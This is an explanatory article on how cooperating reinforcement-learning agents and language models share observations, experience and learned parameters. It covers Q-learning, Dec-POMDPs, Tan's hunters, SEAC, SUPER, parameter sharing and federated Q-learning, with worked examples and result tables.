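# How cooperating AI agents communicate and learn from each other's experience

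## Why would cooperating agents need to tell each other anything?

Cooperative multi-agent learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how several programs learn to work towards a shared goal. Each program, called an agent, observes its surroundings, acts, and learns from the results. The agents may be robots pushing a box together, controllers of traffic lights, units in a strategy game, or language models dividing up a piece of software. In most teams, each agent sees only part of the world and experiences only part of what happens, and communication is the obvious way to fill in the rest. An agent can send its current sensor readings, a record of what it tried yesterday, or the knowledge it has distilled from thousands of attempts. But sending information uses resources and does not always help the receiver. Much of the theory comes from work on agents trained by reinforcement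 learning, and most of its vocabulary also applies to teams of language models.

### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, guided by a score. At each step the agent receives an observation, picks an action, and then receives a numerical reward and the next observation. These four items make up one transition, and the sequence of transitions in one attempt at a task is a trajectory. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. A good policy collects as much reward as possible over the long run, so a hunting robot should accept a penalty on each of ten steps if a catch follows.

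Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins devised in the late 1980s, finds such a policy by keeping a table of Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a given situation is the total future reward that the agent can expect after taking it, with later rewards counting for somewhat less than early ones. After each transition the agent corrects one entry of the table:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

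Here s is the situation, a the action taken, r the reward and s′ the next situation. The maximum runs over all actions b available in s′. The discount γ sets how much future rewards count, and the step size α sets how much one experience changes the stored value.

For example, in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026) trained simulated predators with α = 0.25 and γ = 0.9, and deducted 5 points for every step. Suppose a predator has a stored value of 20 for moving left. It moves left, loses 5 points, and arrives in a position whose best action has a stored value of 50. On this evidence, moving left is worth −5 + 0.9 × 50 = 40. The stored value moves a quarter of the way from 20 to 40, and becomes 25. Over many repetitions, the value of a catch spreads back through the table to the moves that lead to it.

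The agent mostly takes the action with the highest Q-value and sometimes tries another at random, since an untested action might be better. Watkins and Peter Dayan proved that a single learner's table converges on the best policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. The proof assumes that the agent can tell situations apart and that the environment's rules stay fixed, but both assumptions usually fail in a team.

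### Several learners, one reward

The standard model of a cooperative team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) defines it as a tuple ⟨I, S, A, T, R, Ω, O⟩, whose parts are as follows.

- I is the set of agents.
- S is the set of states the world can be in.
- A contains a set of actions A_i for each agent i. One action from every agent makes a joint action **a**.
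- T(s′ | s, **a**) is the probability that the world moves from state s to s′ after the joint action.
- R(s, **a**) is the reward, a single number for the whole team.
- Ω contains a set of possible observations Ω_i for each agent.
- O(**o** | **a**, s′) is the probability that the agents receive the observations **o**, one each, when the joint action has led to s′.

At each step, every agent chooses an action based only on its own observations so far. The world then changes, the team receives a reward, and each agent gets a new private observation. The aim is to find one policy per agent so that together they maximize the expected total reward, either over a fixed number of steps (the horizon) or over an endless run with later rewards discounted.

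Partial observability is the difficulty stated explicitly in the definition. A hunter with no prey in view can't tell whether its partner, just out of sight, has cornered one. A single agent with poor sensors can summarize its history as a probability for each possible state. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* points out that a team member generally has no such summary. Its best action depends on what its teammates will do, and they act on observations it has never received.

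Learning also makes the environment non-stationary for each agent, because the other agents keep changing their policies. Suppose two hunters can each go for a prey on the left or one on the right, and they earn a reward of 1 only if they choose the same prey. While the partner goes left 80% of the time, going left is worth 0.8. If the partner then learns to go left only 20% of the time, the same action is worth 0.2. The stored Q-value is now badly wrong even though the prey haven't changed, and so is any lesson drawn from the older transitions.

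The shared reward R causes a third problem, credit assignment, which means working out how much each agent contributed. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (2012) describes a test in which six agents each received the average of all their rewards. In one set of runs, the agents did worse on average than when they competed. The paper's explanation is that each agent's reward now also depended on what the other five did. If an agent earns 6 points for the group, its own reward rises by only 1, and chance changes in the other agents' results can easily move it by more. Removing an agent that acted at random raised the results slightly above the competitive ones, but only after many iterations and not equally for the three learners.

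In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved that deciding whether two or more agents can reach a given total reward in a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete. This result, which dates from 2000, means that no algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time, and that the worst cases most likely need doubly exponential time. For example, if two agents each have two possible observations and two actions, a four-step policy must specify an action for 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 different histories. Each agent therefore has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 policies, and the pair has about a billion combinations. A fifth step raises that to more than four billion billion.

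Communication can remove much of this difficulty. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) proved that if agents can share all their observations instantly, without noise or penalty, the team's problem reduces to that of a single decision-maker who holds the pooled observations. That problem is still hard in general, but if the pooled observations always identify the state, the time to solve it grows only polynomially with the number of states. Some teams have an easier problem even without communicating. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), the complexity falls from NEXP-complete to NP-complete when the agents' observations together reveal the state and each agent affects and observes only its own part of the world.

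### When a message is worth its cost

Communicating over a real channel usually takes resources. Pynadath and Tambe therefore add messages to the model and include a term for each one in the team's reward, which is either zero or negative. A message can increase the team's reward only by changing the agents' actions.

In a simple game, a reward of 1 is hidden behind one of two doors, each equally likely, and an agent may open only one. With no information, the agent earns 0.5 on average. If a teammate sends a report that identifies the right door 80% of the time, the agent can follow it and earn 0.8 on average. The report adds 0.3, so the teammate should send it if doing so reduces the team's reward by less than that.

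Suppose instead that the receiver already has its own signal, which is also right 80% of the time and independent of the report. The signal and the report are both right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. They disagree with probability 0.32, and then each is equally likely to be right, so the receiver wins half the time whichever door it opens, which adds 0.16. The total is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, the same as the receiver's chance of winning with its own signal alone, so the report doesn't improve this choice even though it is as accurate as before.

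The report is still informative. When the two signals agree, the receiver can be 94% sure of its door (0.64 out of 0.68), and when they disagree, only 50%. But if the receiver must open one of the two doors, knowing how sure it is doesn't help. If it can instead open neither door for a guaranteed reward of 0.6, it should do so whenever the signals disagree. Its expected reward then becomes 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.6 = 0.832, and the same report is worth 0.032.

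The values of messages don't add up either. In the original game, two independent reports of this quality let the receiver go with the majority of three signals, which is right 89.6% of the time. Together the reports are worth 0.096, although either alone would be worth nothing. A designer who tests messages one at a time and drops each one that makes no difference could throw away a useful pair.

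So accuracy alone does not make a message useful. The message has to tell the receiver something it does not know and cannot work out for itself, and it has to arrive while it could still change the receiver's choice. The receiver must also be able to interpret it. A report that is wrong 80% of the time is as useful as the original one to an agent that has learned to open the other door, while an agent that follows it literally earns 0.2. The same reasoning applies to whole classes of task. Pynadath and Tambe show that communication makes no difference to performance when every agent already observes the full state or when no agent observes anything.

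Weighing a message's benefit against its cost is easy with two doors but hard in almost any other problem. STEAM, a teamwork system that Tambe built in the 1990s, uses a simple rule. An agent that notices the team has reached its goal announces this if τ × C_mt > C_c, where τ is the probability that some teammates have not noticed, C_mt is the cost of their carrying on regardless, and C_c is the cost of the announcement. If τ is 20% and C_mt is 10, the agent makes the announcement whenever C_c is below 2. Pynadath and Tambe compared this rule with an exact calculation and found that STEAM tends to communicate too much across a significant range of tasks. However, the exact calculation has to add up rewards over every possible sequence of states and observations. With ten states, ten joint observations and five steps left, there are (10 × 10)⁵, or ten billion, sequences.

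### What agents can pass on, and when

The door example involves only one kind of content, a report on the current situation. Nunes and Oliveira distinguish this kind from two others in *On Learning by Exchanging Advice*, and each has its own limits.

When teammates share their current observations, an agent in effect gains extra sensors spread around the environment. It does not control where those sensors point, because its teammates move them for their own purposes, and it may need prior knowledge to relate their readings to its own.

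Sharing past experience, meaning transitions or whole trajectories, requires less of the receiver. The agents must face similar problems, but they can run quite different learning algorithms. Nunes and Oliveira warn that heavy exchange can lead all the agents to follow the same path, so the group loses the advantage of exploring several places at once.

Agents can also share what they have already learned. Reinforcement learners usually do this by passing on the numbers in a policy or Q-table, which are useful only to an agent with a similar internal structure. Language-model agents can write a lesson in words, so the recipient's internal structure matters less. If agents share experience or parameters without restriction, the group becomes a single learner acting through several agents.

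Some channels are open only during training, in a simulator or a data centre, where bandwidth is plentiful. Others have to work during the task, when a radio may be slow or jammed. Many systems use centralised training with decentralised execution. The training procedure has access to all the agents' information, and afterwards each agent acts on its own observations. *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) finds this arrangement in many of the early systems that learned to communicate. QMIX, a method for splitting a team's value into one value per agent, also depends on it. Two robots trained this way can learn to search different halves of a building, but if one finds the exit during a real search, the other can't know that from its training.

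Agents can also tell each other about the rewards they receive. Nunes and Oliveira describe experiments from 1996 in which Maja Matarić had robots share both sensor data and rewards with others nearby, to deal with hidden states and credit assignment together. The robots did better at pushing a block and at foraging.

### Tan's hunters

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, 1993) compares sharing observations, experience and learned policies on the same task, in which hunters chase randomly moving prey on a small grid. A hunter receives a reward for a capture and a small penalty for each move that doesn't capture prey. It sees only the cells around it, and its observation is the relative position of the nearest prey, or a default value if none is in view. A hunter that can see two cells in each direction has 26 possible observations, made up of 25 prey positions and the default. With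 four moves available for each observation, its Q-table has 104 entries.

The benchmark was independent hunters that each learned with their own table and shared no information. Tan measured the average number of steps to a capture during training, when hunters still chose partly at random, and in tests after their performance had settled.

Tan first tested sharing observations. A scout that wandered at random and could not catch prey sent its action and sensation to a single hunter at every step. The hunter used the scout's view only when it could not see a prey itself. The scout helped the hunter catch prey in fewer steps, and it helped more the further it could see. Tan then let two hunters scout for each other. Sharing helped in both training and tests when the hunters had the longest sight, but only in tests when they had middling sight. With the shortest sight, it made training worse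 and left test results unchanged. Tan explains that a short-sighted hunter could not stay close to a prey long enough for its partner to learn to catch up.

For the trials of learned knowledge and experience, the hunters stopped sharing sensations and did one of the following:

- both hunters used and updated a single table, which researchers now call parameter sharing;
- each kept its own table, and the two averaged their tables every 10, 50 or 200 steps;
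- a hunter that made a capture sent its partner the whole trajectory, and the partner replayed it to update its own table;
- an expert that always took the shortest path to the prey supplied trajectories to two novices.

All of these methods sped up learning, and sharing the expert's trajectories sped it up most. Tan found no conclusive winner among the others, and the best interval for averaging depended on how far the hunters could see. Independent hunters eventually reached the same level of performance. Part of the speed-up arises because Tan plots performance against the number of trials, and a hunter that also replays its partner's captures makes more updates per trial. Sharing gave the hunters more experience for the same time in the world, but it used bandwidth. Tan estimates that, for two hunters, swapping trajectories takes about as much bandwidth as using a common table, while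 sending whole tables makes sense only if they are small or the exchange is infrequent.

In the last set of experiments, a capture needed two hunters, both on the prey's cell or next to it. Independent hunters did poorly. With two prey on the grid, each hunter tended to run straight at one, they often chose different ones, and their performance never settled. Tan then let each hunter observe its partner's position. These hunters started more slowly than the independent ones but soon overtook them. Hunters that also sent each other their sensations started even more slowly and finished best. As with the longer-sighted scouts, sharing improved the hunters' final performance, which swapping tables or trajectories had not done. The advantage held even with a single prey, when the hunters did not have to agree on a target, and Tan suspects that the partners had learned to herd it.

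The slow starts happen because adding the partner's position greatly increases the number of situations an agent has to learn. If that position can take as many values as the prey's, the 26 situations in the table become 26 × 26 = 676, and each further teammate multiplies the number again. This also explains how free messages could harm training, even though Pynadath and Tambe prove that under free communication, sharing everything is at least as good as any other way of communicating. Their theorem is about the best possible policy given the available information, but a learner still has to find that policy, and every extra input gives it more situations to explore.

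Atif and colleagues met the same obstacle when they returned to the hunting task in 2026. They set two predators against two prey and compared separate Q-tables with a central table for each team, which stored a value for every pair of actions and learned from the team's summed reward. The central table left both predators and prey worse off, and its predators coordinated no more than the separate learners did. It helped only when both predators acted on the best joint action in the table, which cut capture time by 42% on a 5×5 grid against faster prey, with unlimited stamina. On an 8×8 grid, with some 11 million possible states, it did not help, because in most states the predators had never tried the best joint action. A central table also had less to add than in Tan's joint task, because each predator could already see where all four animals were and could capture prey alone.

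## How can one agent learn from another agent's experience?

When Tan's hunters replayed a partner's captures, they applied the ordinary Q-learning update to moves they had not made. This works because the update depends only on where an action led and what reward it brought. If moving left took the partner to a better position, the value of moving left should rise in both hunters' tables. Researchers call such methods off-policy because they can learn from actions generated by a different policy. Many modern agents instead use on-policy methods, which assume that the data come from the agent's own current policy, so they can't simply replay a partner's transitions.

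### Correcting for who chose the action

An actor-critic agent, a common on-policy kind, has two neural networks. The actor is its policy, which takes in an observation and gives each action a probability. The critic estimates the total future reward to expect from an observation o, written V(o). After a transition with reward r and next observation o′, the agent computes the advantage,

A = r + γ V(o′) − V(o)

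which is how much better the outcome was than the critic's estimate. A positive advantage raises the probability of the action, and a negative one lowers it. The agent averages these adjustments over its own choices, so an action it takes often has more influence than one it takes rarely. A partner with different habits would supply the wrong mix of actions.

Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020), in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, correct the mix with a weight. In their method, SEAC, every agent keeps its own actor and critic. At each step, agent i updates its actor on its own transition and on the transition of every other agent k, by minimizing the loss

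L_i = − A_i log π_i(a_i | o_i) − λ Σ_{k≠i} w_ik A_ik log π_i(a_k | o_k)

where w_ik = π_i(a_k | o_k) / π_k(a_k | o_k)

The first term is the ordinary actor-critic loss. In the second, π_i(a_k | o_k) is the probability that agent i would have taken agent k's action if it had seen what k saw, and π_k(a_k | o_k) is k's own probability of taking it. A_ik is the advantage of k's transition, calculated with i's critic. The number λ sets how much other agents' experience counts overall. Christianos and colleagues set it to 1 and found that a wide range of values worked about equally well. The critic also learns from all agents' transitions, with the same weights on its squared errors.

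Suppose a partner turns left at a junction half the time, while the learner does so one time in ten. Over 100 visits, the partner makes about 50 left turns and the learner would make about 10. Weighting each of the partner's left turns by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 gives a total of 50 × 0.2 = 10, which matches the learner's.

Now suppose the learner turns left half the time and the partner one time in twenty. The weight is 0.5/0.05 = 10, so the partner's five left turns in 100 visits count as 50. This is again right on average, but it depends on very few turns. Over 20 visits the weights should add up to 10, but there is a 36% chance that the partner never turns left, which makes the total zero, and if it turns left three times the total is 30. The variance of this total is 19 times what it would be if the learner had made the visits itself. An unusually high or low reward on one of those turns also counts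 ten times.

This technique, called importance weighting, therefore works best between agents that behave alike. In SEAC's tests, most weights stayed between 0.5 and 1.5. The agents started from different random networks and ended with similar but not identical policies, and Christianos and colleagues saw no serious instability from the weighting. The weight corrects for how often the partner chose an action, but not for which situations the partner got into. This is an advantage when rewards are rare, because the partner may have reached a place the learner has never found.

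### What sharing everything achieved

Christianos and colleagues tested SEAC in four environments where most transitions bring no reward at all.

- In predator-prey, three predators earn a reward only when at least two of them reach the prey together.
- In a StarCraft battle, three marines fight three others and learn only at the end whether they won.
- In level-based foraging, agents of different skill levels collect food, and some items need several agents to lift them at once.
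- In a robot warehouse, each robot sees the 3×3 cells around it and earns 1 point for delivering a requested shelf. It then has to put that shelf back in an empty place before it can fetch another.

The main baselines were independent actor-critic agents, which learn only from their own transitions, and a single network that all agents share. The shared network also learns from every agent's data, so any advantage SEAC has over it can't come from data volume alone. The other baselines were QMIX; MADDPG, whose critics use all agents' observations and actions during training; and ROMA, in which agents develop roles. The table shows final returns, averaged over five runs.

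| Task | Independent | Shared network | SEAC | QMIX | MADDPG | ROMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey | −0.04 | −0.04 | 1.93 | 0.05 | 2.04 | 0.04 |
| StarCraft, 3 marines | −0.13 | −0.14 | −0.03 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Foraging, 15×15 grid | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Cooperative foraging, 8×8 grid | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Warehouse, 10×11, 4 robots | 40.10 | 36.79 | 45.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
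| Warehouse, 10×20, 4 robots | 13.75 | 9.53 | 23.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

SEAC's final returns in training were about 70% higher than independent learning's and 160% higher than the shared network's on the larger warehouse, the hardest of the four warehouse tasks. The three methods did not differ significantly on the easiest foraging task, where exploration hardly matters. SEAC failed at StarCraft, where a return near zero means that the marines had learned to run away instead of fighting.

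Tan's independent hunters eventually caught up with those that shared, but the independent agents compared with SEAC did not catch up on the harder tasks. Christianos and colleagues attribute this to unequal progress. If one robot learns to deliver shelves before the others do, it takes most of the requests, and the others have fewer chances to learn what a delivery is worth. Predators that must arrive together gain nothing if only one of them is skilled. Agents that share experience improve at about the same rate. In the warehouse, SEAC's returns began to rise after roughly 1/N of the steps that N independent agents needed, and sharing increased running time by less than 4%.

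QMIX's zeros in the warehouse are weaker evidence against QMIX than they seem. *MARL Warehouse Robots* (2025) reports that QMIX learned nothing in 2 million steps with default settings, but with tuned settings and 20 to 30 million steps it reached returns of 3.25 with two robots and 2.10 with four in the 10×20 warehouse. If both papers count returns in the same way, these are still far below SEAC's 23.96. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), which studies how to explain trained teams to people, still uses SEAC as one of two training methods on foraging, warehouse and rescue tasks.

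### Sending only the surprises

SEAC needs every agent to receive every transition. Gerstgrasser, Danino and Keren (2024), in *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether sharing a small fraction of them would be enough. Their method, SUPER, works with deep Q-learning, in which a neural network replaces the Q-table. Each agent stores its transitions in a replay buffer and learns from small batches drawn from it. SUPER adds a step before learning, in which each agent sends a few of its new transitions to the others, which add them to their own buffers. Because Q-learning is off-policy, the agents can learn from these shared transitions without importance weights.

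An agent chooses what to send by the size of its prediction error,

|δ| = | r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) |

This is the gap between the stored value of an action and the value that the new transition suggests. For the predator in the earlier example, it was 40 − 20 = 20. In the main version of SUPER, each agent keeps a list of its last 1,500 errors and sends a new transition if its error would rank in the top fraction β of that list. With β = 0.1, the error must be at least as large as the 150th largest. Another version chooses transitions at random, giving those with larger errors a higher chance of being sent. It did about as well or worse, perhaps because each transition gets only one chance, so an agent may never send an important one.

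SUPER's clearest gain came in Pursuit, a game where eight pursuers chase 30 randomly moving evaders on a 16×16 grid and at least two pursuers must surround an evader to catch it. After 800,000 steps, independent learners had a total reward of 181.4, and learners with SUPER had 454.5. Both used the same learning settings and differed only in the sharing step. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues varied β from 0.0001 to 1, sending between 1% and 10% of transitions gave the best results. Sending everything gave slightly lower final rewards than sending nothing, and sending a small random sample brought no significant gain. In a second game, Battle, sending everything and sending a random sample again did clearly worse than SUPER. In a third, Adversarial Pursuit, the comparison depended on how long training had run.

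### Why the two results differ

SEAC agents share all their experience and gain a lot from it, while tests of SUPER found no benefit in sharing everything. Gerstgrasser and colleagues discuss this conflict in a footnote. They write that SEAC's own appendix found no improvement from sharing experience in deep Q-learning, and suggest that indiscriminate sharing was the cause. This overstates how negative the appendix's results were. Christianos and colleagues tested a version of Q-learning with shared buffers, and it raised average returns significantly on a foraging task. On a warehouse task, it made results more consistent without raising the average much. They concluded that sharing helped Q-learning, but less than it helped actor-critic agents.

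The difference is probably due partly to how the two kinds of learner use extra data. A SEAC agent adds its partners' transitions to each update, so with four agents it learns from four times as much experience per step. A Q-learning agent draws a fixed-size batch from its buffer (32 transitions in SUPER), and every transition from a partner takes the place of one of its own. In Pursuit, when agents share everything, seven eighths of each buffer comes from other agents. That proportion is 41% at β = 0.1 and under 7% at β = 0.01. The buffer holds 120,000 transitions, so it covers the last 15,000 steps when agents share everything and about 70,000 at β = 0.1. But the loss of an agent's own transitions can't be the whole explanation, because sharing a random tenth takes up as much room as sharing the most surprising tenth and did not help.

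Gerstgrasser and colleagues also ran SEAC on Pursuit. At 800,000 steps it performed well below even the independent Q-learners, and it caught up only after about 8 million. But SEAC differs in its learning algorithm as well as its sharing rule, and on-policy learners like SEAC generally need more steps. Neither paper tested a version of SEAC that shares selectively, which would separate the two effects.

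Later work suggests that the number of agents matters too. In *Selective Experience Sharing in Reinforcement Learning Enhances Interference Management*, Dahal and Vaezi (2025) simulated two mobile-phone base stations, each with a deep Q-learner that sets the power and direction of its signals. A station sent a transition to its neighbour only when interference between the cells exceeded a threshold. The stations shared about a quarter of their experience and reached 98% of the data rate they got by sharing everything, so selection saved bandwidth but didn't improve the result. With only one partner, though, half of each station's buffer is still its own experience even when they share everything.

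Language models trained by reinforcement learning also do best between the extremes. In *Sharing is Caring*, Amico, Andrade and colleagues (2025) trained eight copies of a small model on reasoning puzzles. In every round, each copy learned from eight questions, with eight attempted answers to each. Some of these questions and answers were its own, and the rest came from a common pool. The total reward over training was as follows:

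| Own questions | From other copies | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 562 |
| 6 | 2 | 854 |
| 4 | 4 | 1,093 |
| 2 | 6 | 946 |

When copies took six questions from the pool, performance fluctuated during training. Amico and colleagues think that good models were picking up the answers of worse ones, and that the pool got poorer because each copy drew heavily on it and contributed little. Some of the 94% gain may also come from better questions rather than from other agents' discoveries. Before drawing from the pool, a copy discarded questions whose eight answers had all earned the same reward, since the training method relies on differences in reward. The copies trained without sharing did not filter their questions this way.

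SUPER's selection rule has two weaknesses. *Experience Constrained Hierarchical Federated Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale UAV Teams* (2026) points out that large prediction errors can also come from randomness or unstable training. Suppose an action gives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability. An agent that has learned the correct value, 5, will still record an error of 5 every time, so under SUPER it might keep sending these transitions although they contain nothing new. The rule also relies on the sender's prediction error, but the benefit of sharing a transition depends on what the receiver already knows. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider the sender's error a reasonable stand-in when agents are alike, but do not expect it to work when they are very different.

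### Sharing one network

With parameter sharing, agents don't have to choose what to send because they all use one neural network, much as two of Tan's hunters used a single lookup table. The network has to be trained in a central place, whereas SUPER needs only a narrow channel between agents. The table compares parameter sharing with SUPER in SUPER's three main games, at 800,000 steps for Pursuit and 300,000 for the others.

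| | Pursuit | Battle | Adversarial Pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 181.4 | 9.5 | −719.8 |
| One shared network | −139.0 | 15.2 | −268.8 |
| SUPER | 454.5 | 17.1 | −506.3 |

The shared network did much better than SUPER in Adversarial Pursuit, where the learning agents are prey that lose points whenever a predator tags them. In Battle, where two teams of six fight each other, the two methods performed about equally. In Pursuit, the shared network did worse than no sharing at all. Gerstgrasser and colleagues attribute this to the pursuers' different roles, since they must approach an evader from different directions. In Adversarial Pursuit, every prey plausibly needs much the same skill to escape.

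Sharing a network can make it hard for agents to take different roles. If two pursuers with identical observations have to approach from opposite sides, a shared network gives both the same probability p of going left. They therefore split up with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. With separate networks, one can learn always to go left and the other always to go right. In SEAC's tests, the shared network learned about as quickly as SEAC at first but levelled off at a lower level, which Christianos and colleagues attributed to its identical policies.

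Recent work has found other drawbacks of parameter sharing, which many researchers use by default. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran more than 82,000 experiments on robot hands, drone swarms, traffic lights and power grids. They changed one training setting at a time and then disturbed the agents' observations, actions or surroundings. Parameter sharing could make teams less robust to these disturbances. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a network shared by all agents can contribute to a collapse of cooperation. Giving each subgroup its own network delayed the collapse.

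Agents can share one network and still take on different roles in several ways. The simplest is to add an identity number to each agent's input, so that the two pursuers' inputs differ. *Capability-Aware Shared Hypernetworks for Flexible Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Coordination* (2025) instead uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. The hypernetwork takes in a robot's capabilities and observations and produces a policy for that robot. Because the input describes the robot's capabilities, not its identity, the method can also produce policies for robots that were absent from training. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2025) defines five types of difference between agents and uses measurements of them to adjust, during training, which agents share parameters.

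### When agents are not alike

SEAC and SUPER both assume that a transition means the same thing to the receiver as to the sender. Both require agents to have matching observations and actions. SUPER also requires the environment to react identically to each agent. SEAC's derivation, for two agents, assumes that if they swapped places, their rewards and the environment's response would swap too. This still allows separate rewards and different policies. But even small asymmetries need attention. In the two-player version of the video game *Space Invaders*, each player has a fixed colour, so one player's transitions would mislead the other. Gerstgrasser and colleagues added a coloured bar to the screen to show which player the agent controlled, and swapped the players at random between games.

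The importance weight doesn't help when the agents have different roles. In a warehouse, one robot might lift shelves while another only carries them. Extending an arm beside a shelf earns the lifter a reward but does nothing for the carrier. The weight compares how likely each robot is to choose the action, so if both are equally likely to extend an arm, the weight is 1 even though the carrier wouldn't get the reward.

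Small physical differences between robot arms can make a policy learned on one arm unreliable on another. In *SPACE*, Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to imitate 50 demonstrations of moving a box, recorded on one arm. It succeeded 98% of the time on that arm and 18% on another unit of the same model. The same command moved the two arms differently because of wear, manufacturing differences and details such as cable tension. When the researchers replayed one recorded sequence of commands, the average position error was 6.3 mm on the original arm and 32.6 mm on the other.

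The solution was to share the movement that resulted from an action instead of the sender's commands. The policy learns the movement of the robot's hand, and a small linear model on each robot translates that movement into the robot's own commands. Fitting the model takes ten short random trajectories and less than a minute. Success on the second arm rose to 84%. Between two types of robot, success on a cloth-sweeping task rose from 0% to 92%. These robots learned by imitation and not from rewards, but a shared transition contains the same kind of recorded action, so it would need the same translation.

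Agents that use different learning algorithms can also learn from each other. *Group-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (Wu, Zeng and Mu, 2025) tested this on 43 Atari games by letting such agents exchange action choices and whole neural networks. Of 129 agents, 96% learned faster than they did alone, and 72% learned more than 100 times faster. An agent could adopt a partner's network if it performed better than its own, which makes the largest speed-ups less surprising.

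Sharing experience is harder between language models of different sizes and makes, because they tend to answer differently and split text into tokens differently. In *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models on mathematics problems. Each model wrote several answers per problem, and both learned from all of them. After training, each model worked alone. Plain sharing substantially lowered both models' scores. One model averaged 63.5% across seven tests before training, 68.4% after training alone, and only 58.3% after training on the combined answers. Its stronger partner fell from 78.9% to 69.1%.

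HACPO, the method Zhang and colleagues propose, corrects for differences in ability between models and adjusts the importance weights. A model normally judges an answer against the average reward for that problem, and a strong partner raises that average unfairly. If the learner solves 40% of problems and the partner 80%, HACPO halves the partner's rewards when it computes the learner's average. It also doubles the influence of the partner's answers on the learner and halves the influence of the learner's answers on the partner. HACPO caps the importance weights at 1 and can shrink those below 1 further, for example from 0.9 to 0.81. It also tightens the limits on the weights over the course of each training step. Without any limits, training became unstable.

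With these changes, the two models reached 75.5% and 81.8%. Across three pairs, models trained with HACPO scored an average of 3.6 percentage points higher than models that trained alone on twice as many of their own answers. The stronger models could also learn from the weaker ones. In a pair with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, the smaller model had the higher success rate on 8.4% of the problems analysed.

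In *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models*, Liu, Ram and colleagues (2026) trained a mathematics model alongside a general one and compared three ways of sharing experience between them. Sharing all answers lowered the pair's average accuracy and hurt the weaker model most. Sharing only the rewards, so that each model measured its own answers against a common standard, was stable and mostly matched or beat training alone. The best option was to send a single verified correct answer, and only when the learner had failed a problem in all its own attempts and its partner had solved it.

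This last rule bases sharing on what the receiver needs, which Gerstgrasser and colleagues had suggested as a next step for SUPER. It added less than 1% of the computation needed to generate one set of answers, while sharing everything added as much as generating a full set. The rule requires an automatic way to check that an answer is correct, which is available for mathematics problems but not for many team tasks. Also, each curve in the main comparison comes from a single training run.

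## Which pattern of sharing helps a whole group learn?

Ten agents that share everything collect experience ten times as fast as one. At best, each agent needs to collect only a tenth of the samples it would need alone, and theorists have proved that Q-learning can reach this limit under certain conditions. One condition is that what the agents learn doesn't change the kind of data they collect. When agents use what they have learned to decide what to try next, sharing everything can lead the whole group to settle on a poor solution.

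### Averaging Q-tables

When Tan's hunters averaged their Q-tables from time to time, they were using what researchers now call federated Q-learning. Each of N agents works in its own copy of the same environment and updates its own table for a fixed number of steps. It then sends the table to a central server, which averages every entry,

Q(s, a) ← (1/N) Σ_i Q_i(s, a)

and returns the result, from which all the agents continue. The transitions themselves never leave the agents, which saves bandwidth and keeps the data private.

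Averaging helps because each table contains errors due to chance. One agent may have had good luck with an action that went badly for another, and these errors partly cancel. Four agents can halve their error by averaging their tables, which a lone agent could do only by collecting four times as many samples. To reach a given accuracy, each of N agents therefore needs about 1/N of the samples a lone agent would need. The group uses about as many samples in total as a lone agent would, but collects them in less time.

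Khodadadian, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this speed-up holds even when each agent learns along its own trajectory, where every observation depends on the one before, and makes several updates between averages. However, their guarantee is very loose. Woo, Joshi and Chi (2023), in *The Blessing of Heterogeneity in Federated Q-Learning*, calculated that it improves on the best guarantee for a lone agent only if the number of agents exceeds roughly

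|S|⁶ |A|⁴ / (1 − γ)⁵

where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. For a table the size of Tan's, with 26 situations, four actions and γ = 0.9, that is about 8 million billion agents. Real agents would gain from sharing long before that, but this proof can't show it.

Woo and colleagues proved a much tighter bound. If ε is the largest error allowed in any entry of the table, each agent needs at most about

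1 / (N μ (1 − γ)⁵ ε²)

samples, leaving out constants and logarithms. Here μ measures how often the group visits its least-visited combination of state and action. To find it, one averages each combination's share of visits over all the agents and takes the smallest result. With γ = 0.9, the bound beats the best one for a lone agent once there are more than about ten agents.

The result holds only if all the agents face the same environment and store their values in a table. The required accuracy must be high enough that start-up overhead doesn't matter. The agents must also average their values often enough. In the version where every agent can sample all state-action pairs from a simulator, with a step size of 0.001 and γ = 0.9, 20 agents must average at least every 14 steps, and 100 agents at least every 11. Finally, the agents must together cover every state-action pair, but no single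 agent has to visit them all. A robot that searches only the east wing can still learn correct values for the west wing if other robots search there.

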